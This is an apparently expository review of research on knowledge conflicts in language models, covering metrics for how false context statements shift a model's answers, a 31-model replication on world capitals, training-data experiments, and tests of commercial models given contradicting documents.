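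Context had less influence on answers about familiar entities. In Pythia-6.9B, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes–no questions. The difference tended to grow with model size and was absent in the smallest model, perhaps because it had learned too little about any of the entities.

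The researchers also searched about a third of the training data and counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer. More frequent pairs had lower susceptibility, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. A clearer pattern was that very common pairs seldom had high susceptibility, while rare pairs ranged from low to high.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because only six of the 600 contexts mention any given entity, so the other 594 have 99% of the weight in its susceptibility score. Each context is scored against an average that includes it, so its score can't exceed ln 600, or about 6.4 nats. The six relevant contexts can therefore add at most 0.064 nats to the entity's susceptibility score.

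Liu and colleagues used the same framework with 256 contexts, 8 of them relevant, which puts the limit at 0.17. They measured a mean susceptibility of 0.61 for Pythia-6.9B on open questions. If they also averaged over contexts, most of that score must have come from statements about other entities. Susceptibility in these studies is therefore closer to a measure of how easily unrelated statements distract the model than of how easily a false statement about France overrides "Paris".

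### Whether the scores measure persuasion

A context should have a higher persuasion score if the model adopts the context's answer than if the model keeps its stored answer. Du and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B by generating an answer for every prompt and checking whether it matched the context's answer or the stored one. The contexts whose answers the model adopted scored significantly higher for 59% of the relations when the questions were open, but for only 34% when they were yes–no questions.

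This is weak support. A relation without a significant difference doesn't necessarily contradict the score, because the model may have switched its answer too rarely for the test to detect a difference. But a context can also have a high score because it makes the model more confident in its stored answer. This is a plausible problem for the yes–no questions because the stored answer to all of them was "Yes", so any wording that favoured "Yes" would raise the score without changing the answer.

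Comparing susceptibility scores with the memorisation ratio also gave mixed results. When the researchers calculated the ratio for each entity, the highest scores fell as the ratio rose. On open questions, typical scores mostly fell too, except among the entities with the lowest ratios, where the model may not have known the answer. On yes–no questions, typical scores mostly rose.

The scores hardly changed when the researchers drew new samples of contexts or reworded the yes–no questions. They varied more between the two forms of the open questions, "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and "The capital of Slovenia is", because many more continuations fit the second. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found a mean susceptibility of 0.27 for the question form and 1.05 for the unfinished sentence. Such a large difference from phrasing alone is a good reason to compare models or entities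 only on the same question form.

### A faster estimate, and more models

Six hundred contexts mean 600 runs of the model for each question. Liu and colleagues replaced them with an estimate that needs no contexts at all. It uses the Fisher information J, a matrix that describes how strongly the answer distribution responds to small changes in the vectors the model receives as input. If a context changes those vectors by δ, then for small changes

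KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀ J δ

Liu and colleagues assume that δ averages to zero over contexts and varies equally in every direction. The average then depends only on the trace of J (the sum of its diagonal entries), up to a constant factor. They acknowledge that this assumption has no theoretical motivation. Adding a whole sentence is also not a small change, so the estimate can be trusted only as far as it agrees with the slower method.

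The agreement between the two methods varies by model and question type. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their rank correlation was 0.76 on open questions and 0.47 on yes–no questions. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 0.58 and 0.18. The faster method, however, took 20 minutes instead of 10 hours on 48,800 questions for Llama-3-8B.

Larger models were not consistently less susceptible. By the slower method, mean susceptibility on open questions was 0.54 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.61 for one with about 100 times as many parameters. In the GPT-2 family, it was 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.51 for the largest. Knowing more facts evidently did not make these models more resistant on average, though all of them are small by current standards.

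Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised mean susceptibility on open questions from 0.58 to 0.66 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.59 to 0.61 in Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning increases susceptibility, which fits its purpose of making models respond to what users write. But on yes–no questions, the mean rose in Llama-2-7B and fell slightly in Llama-3-8B.

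Familiarity also had a smaller effect than in the earlier study. Real entities were slightly but consistently less susceptible than invented ones when measured with the slower method, but the faster method showed no such difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in their approximation may explain this.

### Adding a direction

In the table above, the context naming Rome has a persuasion score of 1.73 nats, the same as the context naming London, because the formula gives the same result whichever city gains the probability. Someone studying whether a document can make a model answer "London" would need to tell these two contexts apart.

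Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure movement towards a chosen target distribution T:

targeted persuasion score = W(P₀, T) − W(P_c, T)

P₀ is the answer distribution without the context and P_c is the distribution with it. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted total of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. The researcher chooses the weight for moving probability from each answer to each other answer. The score is positive if the context brings the model closer to the target and negative if it moves the model further away.

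In the basic version, the target puts all probability on one answer, and moving probability there from any other answer costs 1 per unit. The distance is then just the probability that the target still lacks, so the score reduces to

P(target with context) − P(target without context)

Towards London, the context naming London scores 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, and the one naming Rome scores 0. Towards Paris, both score −0.60.

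The log-odds of London over Paris rise by 4.5 with the context naming London, but also by 1.1 with the one naming Rome, because Paris becomes less likely. The basic targeted score shows no movement towards London with the Rome context, but when probabilities are near 0 or 1, it barely changes even if the log-odds change a lot.

As a check, Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. Scores towards the false answer were generally higher when the model gave that answer. Some contexts scored high even though the model did not give the false answer, so they had shifted much of the probability towards it without making it the most likely answer.

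A distance-based version also counts probability that moves closer to the target answer without reaching it. If the model rates a film from 0 to 9, the distance between two ratings can be their difference divided by 9. With a target of 9, a review that moves the model from certainty in 3 to certainty in 7 scores (6 − 2)/9 = 0.44, whereas its basic score is 0. For answers that are not numbers, the distance can be based on how similar their meanings are.

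Nguyen and colleagues used the film ratings to test whether a review's position matters. For each of 1,000 films, they generated nine positive reviews and one negative one, then placed the negative review in each of the ten positions while keeping the others in order. They then checked which positions produced outliers, defined as scores more than three times as far from the median as is typical.

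The negative review lowered the distance-based score most when it came first or last. This held for all four tested sizes of Qwen-2.5, and most clearly for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters. The models' actual ratings showed no such pattern.

When the researchers combined up to ten reviews, those that contradicted the majority had less influence than their individual scores would suggest. Position may explain part of this, because the researchers put the contradictory reviews in the middle, where reviews have the least effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being outnumbered weakened them.

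The sign of the score was useful in a practical task, rating sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right. It distinguished context that moved the model towards the average expert rating from context that moved it away, while a persuasion score without a direction would have counted both as influence. Adding detailed definitions to the prompt moved Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct only slightly towards the experts, by an average of 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones. Five worked examples moved it towards the experts by 0.062 on social issues, but away from them by 0.072 on economic issues.

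The targeted score needs a finite list of answers, so it does not apply directly to open-ended writing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping free-form answers by meaning as a possible workaround.

### Confidence Gain

A simpler measure looks only at how certain the model is. Bi and colleagues call it Confidence Gain:

Confidence Gain = H(without context) − H(with context)

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, in bits. It is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A context that supports the stored answer should make the model more certain, giving a positive Confidence Gain, while a conflicting context should make it less certain, giving a negative one. In the invented example, if "other" counts as one answer, entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.37 bits with either false context, so the Confidence Gain is −0.76 bits.

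On questions from Google searches, Bi and colleagues found that supporting passages lowered the entropy markedly, while conflicting ones raised it, though less clearly in some models. Their method, CK-PLUG, uses this change in entropy, called the Confidence Gain, to determine when to intervene. When the Confidence Gain at a token is low enough, CK-PLUG combines the model's predictions with and without the context, with a setting α controlling how much each contributes. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged.

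On the same questions with false passages, changing α moved Llama-3-8B's memorisation ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%. With α set fully towards the context, 82.4% of responses still contained either the true answer or the false one, close to the 83.7% without CK-PLUG. Output quality fell when the researchers removed the switch and adjusted every token, with 53.8% of responses containing either answer.

Confidence Gain can still miss the strongest kind of conflict. Suppose a false statement swaps the original probabilities of Paris and London, so that London has 0.90 and Paris 0.02. The model is as certain as before, so the Confidence Gain is zero. Yet the context has almost completely overridden the stored answer, with a divergence of 3.35 nats from the context-free distribution and a basic targeted score of 0.88. A negative Confidence Gain is a sign that the model is uncertain between answers,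 which is useful for deciding when to intervene, but it does not measure how far the context has moved the prediction.

### From the size of an effect to its route

All these measures work on the model's output, so in mediation analysis terms they describe total effects. Together they can show how much a context changed the answer distribution and towards which answer, but not how the change came about inside the network.

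Probabilities don't fully determine the logits. In the invented example, the context naming London could have raised London's logit by 3.4 and lowered Paris's by 1.1. It could also have left Paris's logit unchanged and raised London's by 4.5, with the other answers' logits rising by 1.1 more than in the first case. Softmax turns both sets of logits into the same distribution, so every score is identical. Something in the network may be suppressing Paris in the first case, but this need not be so in the second. To find out which case is true, a researcher would have to examine the logits and patch the states behind them.

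## World capitals: stored and stated answers in 31 models

The prompt about France and London follows a pattern from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts, ran them on the GPT-2 family and on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and checked which city each generated sentence contained. Pythia-1.4B gave the stored capital 43% of the time and the stated one 26% of the time.

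Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. Models kept the stored capital more often when the country was common in that text. They were more likely to repeat the stated city when its name was rare, such as Palikir, than when it was common, such as Beijing. Larger models kept more stored answers, first for the most common countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones. Yu and colleagues also looked for attention heads responsible for each answer, but their claims about frequency and size are based only on the models' answers.

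Those claims came from one kind of fact, one wording and models that are very small by today's standards. In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, eleven from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and nine from Mistral's Ministral-3 family. Their 47,299 capital prompts cover 218 countries. They added five other relations from ParaConflict, a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong built for *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025).

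The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they had the model write up to ten tokens and searched them for the stored answer or the context answer. In the second, they compared the log-probabilities of those two answers and counted the higher one. The two methods agree closely on how often a model keeps its stored answer (a correlation of 0.98) and less closely on how often it gives the context answer (0.73). Models sometimes write a third answer, which the second method cannot record.

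### Larger models keep more stored answers

Fouilhé and colleagues ranked the models by number of parameters and by how often they kept the stored answer, then correlated the two rankings.

| Relation | Prompts | Stored answer kept, average of 31 models | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
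| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |

The trend is uneven within families. On capitals, the correlation is 0.90 among the Qwen3 base models but only 0.14 among those with further training. It is 1.00 in each of the three Ministral-3 groups, but each group has only three models, and three models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six.

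Among the Pythia models, the one with 2.8 billion parameters kept the most capitals, about 64%. The two larger models kept 34% (6.9 billion) and 44% (12 billion). Pythia-2.8B was the largest Pythia model in the 2023 study, so the trend looked steadier there than it does with the two larger models included.

### Facts the model never stored

A false statement can override an answer only if the model has stored it, so Fouilhé and colleagues also tested all six relations without the false statement, using unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Poland is". Across the six relations, Pythia-160M completed 13% of the sentences correctly and Pythia-12B 53%. The Qwen3 base models ranged from 28% to 64%, and the Ministral-3 base models reached 78%.

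All the GPT-2 models and every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on book authors, so when they gave the answer from the context, they were not overriding a stored one.

The table's correlations with size cover all prompts, even those about facts a model could not recall, so they partly measure how many more facts the larger models can recall. Capitals and official languages give a cleaner test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of those facts. These two relations also have the weakest correlations. Size does seem to help a model hold on to a fact it has learned, but by less than the correlations of about 0.8 suggest.

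Another, more lenient check compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one when neither appeared in the prompt. Every model favoured the right answer at least 50% of the time on every relation. Guessing would also score 50%, so the lowest scores are little evidence that the models have stored the facts.

### The frequency effect and its exceptions

Alibaba and Mistral do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the country names in it. Fouilhé and colleagues instead used word frequencies from web pages, Wikipedia and news, and divided the countries into ten groups from rarest to most common. A model counted as following the 2023 pattern if the correlation between a country's frequency and the survival of its stored capital was at least 0.3, and if survival was at least 5 percentage points higher in the most common group than in the rarest.

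Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. Pythia-12B, for example, kept 11% of the capitals in the rarest group and 75% in the most common one. Only three of the nine Ministral-3 models met both, although several others showed a large difference between the rarest and most common groups.

The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.07. The Qwen3-14B result may mean very little, because the model kept only 0–2% of the stored capitals in every group, which left almost nothing for frequency to explain. Qwen3-32B kept 9–16%, which is also low. The base version of Qwen3-14B is a more convincing exception. It kept 21–32% in every group, high enough for a frequency effect to show, but the correlation was −0.02.

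Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a reported 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and that may be enough for the model to firmly store the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. Alternatively, the word list may be a poor guide to Qwen3's training data. The smaller Qwen3 base models weaken both explanations as they stand, because they were trained on the same reported number of tokens, yet their correlations with the same word list range from 0.58 to 0.72. If abundant data removes the frequency effect, it apparently does so only in a model large enough to store what is in that data.

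### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training includes instruction tuning and the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. In Qwen3, it lowered the share of stored capitals by an average of 10 percentage points across five model sizes. It raised the share by 41 points in Ministral-3 Instruct and lowered it by 14 in Ministral-3 Reasoning. The share changed more in some individual models, falling from 28% to 1% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rising from 43% to 88% in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct.

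Averaged over all six relations, the changes were −12.7 points for Qwen3, +20.9 for Ministral-3 Instruct and −5.0 for Ministral-3 Reasoning. The direction of the change sometimes differed between relations. Post-training raised the share of capitals that Qwen3-8B kept by 5 points but lowered the share of book authors it kept by 60 points.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the chat template that marks where a user's message begins and ends. This keeps the comparison with base models clean, but people normally use assistants with the template. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models on finding one sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most of the instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions with the chat template and recovered without it. Llama-2-13B-Chat,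 for example, recalled 92.1% of the hidden sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without. The template reduced the models' attention to the user's text. Although no stored fact competed with the hidden sentence, the results give some reason to suspect that plain prompts overstate how readily post-trained models follow context in normal use.

The result of post-training may also depend on when it stops. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested three base models repeatedly during instruction tuning, using prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. During tuning on Tulu, a general instruction dataset, the share of Llama2-7B's answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then dropped to about 35%. The model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving during the drop.

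Goyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mixture of examples in the training data. Some examples include a passage with information the model lacks. These produce the largest errors early in training, so the model first learns to use the passage. Once those errors have shrunk, more of the remaining improvement comes from examples whose passage only repeats what the model already knows, and on these the model can do better by relying on its weights. A difference in data or training length could therefore move two model families in opposite directions, though neither study tested this for Qwen3 and Ministral-3.

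### Text between the statement and the question

In the standard prompt, the question comes directly after the false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about the biology of plant cells between the two. The share of prompts on which Pythia-2.8B favoured the stated capital over the stored one then rose from 29% to 93%. The share rose from 47% to 95% in Pythia-1.4B, but only from 51% to 62% in Pythia-12B.

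Other model families responded differently. The same paragraph lowered the share of context answers by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. It raised the share by 23 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Reasoning model.

The paragraph's position mattered. When it came before the false statement, putting the statement directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the context answer on only 41% of prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that this is puzzling, because a simple preference for copying recent text should make the statement most influential when it is closest to the question.

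When the prompt combined a negated statement, such as "The capital of Poland is not London", with the biology paragraph, Pythia-2.8B still favoured the named city over the true capital in 64% of cases. Without the paragraph, it did so in 9%. The paragraph therefore seems to make this model repeat the named city, whether or not the prompt says it is the capital. The smallest Pythia model favoured the named city even without the paragraph, on 97% of the negated prompts and 96% of the ordinary ones. A context answer from a model like this is poor evidence that it processed the statement's meaning.

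Text about the topic had more consistent effects. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim raised the share of context answers in all 31 models. The median increase was 19 points, and the largest was 57, from 39% to 97% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Repeating the bare statement once brought the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

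True statements about other countries' capitals mostly had the opposite effect, lowering Pythia-12B's rate from 51% to 31%. The false statement had the least influence when these true statements surrounded it. It determined Pythia-1.4B's preference on 8% of prompts when it was in the middle of 512 tokens of them, compared with 30% when it was at the beginning.

### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues then changed only the text after the false statement. Besides the standard question, they tried four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They gave each model 2,000 prompts with each wording.

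Qwen3-14B kept the stored capital on 0% of prompts with the standard question, 71% with the plain unfinished sentence and 95% with "Of course". The paper's figure of 95 points is the difference between the highest and lowest of these shares. It is the largest difference between any two of the five wordings in any of the 31 models when no text is inserted before the question.

The maximum effect on stored answers is 95 points, although the abstract gives it as 80. In the appendix, the 80 belongs to a different comparison, in which wording could shift the Pythia models' share of context answers by 80 points or more, with and without the biology paragraph. The smallest effects on stored answers were in GPT-2, at 7 to 16 points.

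The 95% also shows that Qwen3-14B has the capitals stored, so its near-total failure to give them after the standard question is a real override. The frequency effect might reappear in this model with the plain unfinished sentence, which leaves far more room for variation.

Some of these wordings are not neutral paraphrases. "Of course" suggests that something widely known will follow, while "I learned that" can refer back to the statement the model has just read. The Pythia results fit this reading. With the biology paragraph in the prompt, models of most sizes gave the context answer almost every time after "I learned that", but those with at least 1.4 billion parameters gave it at most 20% of the time after "Of course".

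The wording of the false statement can matter as much. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told Qwen2.5-7B either that grass "is definitely purple" or that this was an unverified rumour. The model followed the claim in 90% of the confident cases and 14% of the rumour cases. It is sensible to give a rumour less weight, but the model was also influenced by irrelevant text. In a similar test with facts about countries, the difference between high and low authority shrank from 45 points to 12 when Shih and colleagues added lines that did not change the task, such as statements identifying each entity with itself.

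Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 capital prompts per condition to see where in the network the two answers diverge. The conditions included prompts with and without the biology paragraph, and with ordinary and negated statements. They compared the first token of each city at the last position of the prompt. In every family, the two tokens separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The researchers don't name a single layer, but in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the second half begins at layer 13.

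### How training data creates the balance

Training a language model to predict the next token teaches it both to recall facts and to copy them from context. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied which features of the training text determine how much a model relies on each. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study.

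During training, they measured how often a model could recall these facts unaided and how often it could read such facts from a passage about someone absent from its training data. They also gave it passages that contradicted the facts it had learned.

In the first corpus, each fact appeared only once per document. Models trained on it learned to recall facts but could not use a passage about a new person, because in training the answer had never appeared earlier in the document.

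In the second corpus, each document contained two differently worded biographies of each of three people, in shuffled order. A model must predict the facts in a person's first biography from its weights, but for the second it can also look back at the first. These models learned to use context before they learned to recall facts from their weights. When the context contradicted a fact they had learned, they consistently followed the context, even though they gave the right answer an average probability of 0.998 without a passage.

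Kim and colleagues then altered each fact in the leading biography with a probability of 1% and left the later one correct. Copying now produced occasional errors, so once a model's recall was more accurate than copying, it did better to rely on its weights. The models followed the context early in training and then switched to their stored answers.

As the models relied more on recall, they lost much of their ability to use context, even for people who were not in their training data. By the end of training, they answered only 31.5% of questions about such people correctly from a passage. Their attention had shifted from the facts in the passage to the name in the question.

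The remedy was to make some people appear much more often than others. In the skewed corpus, a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank, so the second most common person appeared half as often as the first. A model has little chance to memorise facts about the rare people, so looking back at earlier text still helps it, and training maintains that ability. The table shows how often fully trained models correctly read facts about new people.

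| Facts altered in the leading biography | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When trained on documents with skewed frequencies and 1% inconsistency, the models behaved much as Yu and colleagues had described. They learned to keep their stored answers about the most common 5% of people and to follow the context about the rarest 5%, sometimes even when they could recall the fact without it. Skew alone did not produce this result. When the context contradicted stored answers about common people, a model trained on skewed but consistent documents kept its stored answer 19.5% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained with 1% inconsistency.

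The conditions have to be fairly specific. A milder skew did not preserve the use of context, and a stronger one prevented the models from learning to recall facts. The models also failed to learn recall when the researchers doubled the number of people to 100,000, probably because the network was too small. We can therefore infer little about a commercial model from the percentages, but the experiment does establish cause and effect, which comparing finished models cannot do.

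To check this on real models, Kim and colleagues tested versions of Pythia saved at different points in training. Pythia-6.9B also learned to use context before it learned to recall capitals. When the context conflicted with the stored answer, it at first followed the context and later gave the stored answer. OLMo-7B, another open model, developed similarly. These results match the controlled experiments, but they don't show that the same three features of the text were responsible.

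Kim and colleagues also shifted the balance between stored answers and context after pretraining, using 500 more training steps on documents about 1,000 people. Consistent documents made a model follow context more, and inconsistent ones made it keep more of its stored answers, especially those it was confident about. Post-training can thus move a model either way depending on its data, as it did in Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct. Training on Tulu, the dataset on which Llama2-7B's reliance on context rose and then fell, had a net effect towards context. Pythia-6.9B's share of stored answers dropped from 87% to 18%, and OLMo-7B's from 55% to 21%.

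Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found a similar effect in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were about the subject being tested. Models trained with more documents on the subject became better at using supporting documents, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

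The training experiments do not explain everything in the replication. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's lack of a frequency effect would make sense if it had stored all countries about equally well. But when Kim and colleagues made all people equally common and added slight inconsistency, their models ended up keeping the stored answers, whereas this Qwen3 model kept only 28% of the capitals.

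### Whether the balance belongs to the model

Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between stored and context answers "is not a stable, model-level property". Their best evidence is Qwen3-14B, whose share of stored capitals went from 0% to 95% while its weights and the false statement stayed the same. Pythia-6.9B also varied between the two studies, keeping 87% of its stored capitals in the conflict test by Kim and colleagues but only about 34% in the replication, which used a different list of countries and different prompts.

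The researchers also cite the effects of post-training as support. This evidence is weaker because post-training changes the weights. It shows that a model's family is a poor predictor of its behavior, but each model could still have its own fixed balance.

The fluent passage made every model give the context answer more often, and larger models tended to keep their stored answers more often when asked the same question. The results count against describing a model by a single rate, such as its memorisation ratio on one prompt. They don't show whether a model responds predictably to particular kinds of wording, or whether the same components are involved each time.

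The scoring may exaggerate the instability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across prompts was 28 points, compared with half a point when another language model judged the written answers. They conclude that much reported sensitivity to wording comes from probability scoring and rigid answer matching. The capitals replication used both kinds of method.

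This probably does not explain the 95 points. Hua and colleagues varied instructions and answer formats on questions without a conflicting statement, while "Of course" can change which answer fits the sentence. A city name is also easy to recognise in a short answer, and the replication's two scoring methods agreed closely on stored answers. The objection is stronger for context answers after long inserted passages, where the models wrote a third answer more often and the two methods agreed less.

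## Documents that contradict what commercial models know

Companies often connect a chatbot to a search engine or a document store so it can answer from current information. When a document contradicts the model's stored answer, this only helps if the model follows the document, and two widely cited papers report apparently conflicting results on whether models do. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models often kept the stored answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models nearly always adopted the document's answer.

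### Edited passages and rewritten ones

Longpre and colleagues created their contradictions by entity substitution. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. One altered passage read "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917", but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

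The tests used versions of T5, a Google model, trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. The results include only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. When given an edited passage, a T5 trained on Natural Questions, a general question set, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75% of the time. Both models also gave many answers that matched neither passage.

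Much of this reliance on memorised answers came from the question-answering training. The Natural Questions model had a memorisation ratio of 27 to 30% when the answer had appeared in that training, but 1.5% on questions from the same source when it had not. The ratio was higher when the training passages were less likely to contain the answer, perhaps because a model that often receives useless passages learns to ignore them. Adding edited passages to the training data lowered the ratio to between 2 and 3% on questions whose answers had appeared in training.

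Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model to answer questions and give supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. For the capital of the Kingdom of France, the passage named Néma, a town in Mauritania, said the royal palace was there, and cited the French government's website. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its original answer was evidently not firm.

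When two such passages contradicted the stored answer and none supported it, the memorisation ratio on questions about people, places and works was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The highest ratio among the eight models was 15.8%.

The two papers used very different models, but Xie and colleagues also tried entity substitution on theirs. Those models, especially the three commercial ones, kept their stored answers far more often when given substituted passages than when given passages written from scratch. Given "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still named Washington, D.C. Substitution changes the name but leaves the clues around it, so the passage, unlike one written from scratch, contains evidence against its own claim.

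The rewritten passages also offer more support for their claim, so coherence is probably not the only difference. In another test, the researchers gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer and one supporting an opposing answer, and it chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. That share fell to 18.8% when they cut the opposing passage to a bare statement of its answer. Shortening the passage that agreed with ChatGPT made almost no difference.

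Xie and colleagues conclude that models have a strong confirmation bias when documents disagree, preferring whichever document matches the stored answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 showed this most clearly, keeping its stored answer 65% of the time. ChatGPT kept its stored answer only 43% of the time, and the other six models were near an even split, at 46 to 58%. With two passages on each side, all eight models favoured the stored answer, keeping it 54 to 76% of the time.

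### The same false sentence in three settings

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that such studies disagree because they put models in three different situations. A document may stand alone, it may compete with a stored answer that is already active, or the task may specify which source to use. The study tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and creative works that Xie and colleagues had also used. Each document was a single sentence stating a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

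In the simplest setting, this sentence came directly before the question. In a second, the model first answered the question on its own. The user then replied that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. In a third, Jeripity Venkata used 100 of the questions and told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

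| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The percentages in the last column, which range from 6 to 71%, exclude responses that matched neither answer. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies that, out of all 100 questions, Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the sentence on 5, Gemini on 6, Llama on 41 and DeepSeek on 63. When told instead to answer only from the document, all five models followed it almost every time.

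It is less clear why Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about 14 points less often after giving their own answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model's prior commitment. But the user's reply also mentioned a disagreeing source, which the simplest prompt did not, and the model could copy its own answer from the conversation. When the user reported the model's earlier answer within a single message ("You said..."), Claude followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. That message did not mention a disagreeing source either, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of commitment.

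Well-known facts were harder to override. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of the most obscure questions and 71.7% of the most popular ones. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama, but hardly changed for Gemini. When the false sentence stood alone, only Llama showed a large difference between obscure and popular questions. The pattern resembles the frequency effect for capitals in the smaller open models.

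Without any context, however, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly. On obscure questions, the false sentence may often have replaced a guess, so differences in what the models could already answer might explain part of the popularity effect. In the version with "You said...", Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong without context and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups of questions.

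The method has other weaknesses. The scoring looked for matching strings and ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss short surnames. Some of the false answers were impossible, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The study explains the gap between the two older papers by coherence, but it did not test coherence because every context was a single blunt assertion.

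Jeripity Venkata's single-author paper contains errors. Its discussion section states that GPT-5.5 followed the context on 94.6% of well-known facts, but its results section gives that figure for obscure facts. The paper also reports a single rate of 47% for how often models in the 2021 study kept their stored answers, but that study gives a separate rate for each dataset, and the rates differ widely.

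### Tasks that call for different sources

Sun and colleagues varied the task more systematically. They started with questions that have more than one acceptable answer, each supported by a real passage. For each model, they identified the answer it consistently preferred and used a passage supporting a competing answer as the plausible contradiction. GPT-4o then rewrote the passage supporting the preferred answer so that it gave a far-fetched answer instead. If a model's preferred answer was that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, one of Mars's moons, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, while the far-fetched passage attributed them to an alien dance party.

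The researchers gave six models five tasks:

- copying the relevant sentence from the passage
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from stored knowledge alone
- giving both the stored answer and the passage's answer
- answering from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to prefer

Contradictions had little effect on copying, but they lowered performance on the tasks that required knowledge. The largest drop was more than 55 points, for GPT-5.2 when it had to ignore a plausible passage.

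GPT-5.5, by contrast, followed a false sentence on only 5 of 100 questions when told to use its own knowledge. But the two models were also tested differently. GPT-5.2 received a full passage with real support for its claim, whereas GPT-5.5 received a bare assertion and a warning that it might be wrong. The questions for GPT-5.2 also had more than one acceptable answer, so the passage's answer was not necessarily wrong, even though choosing it broke the instruction.

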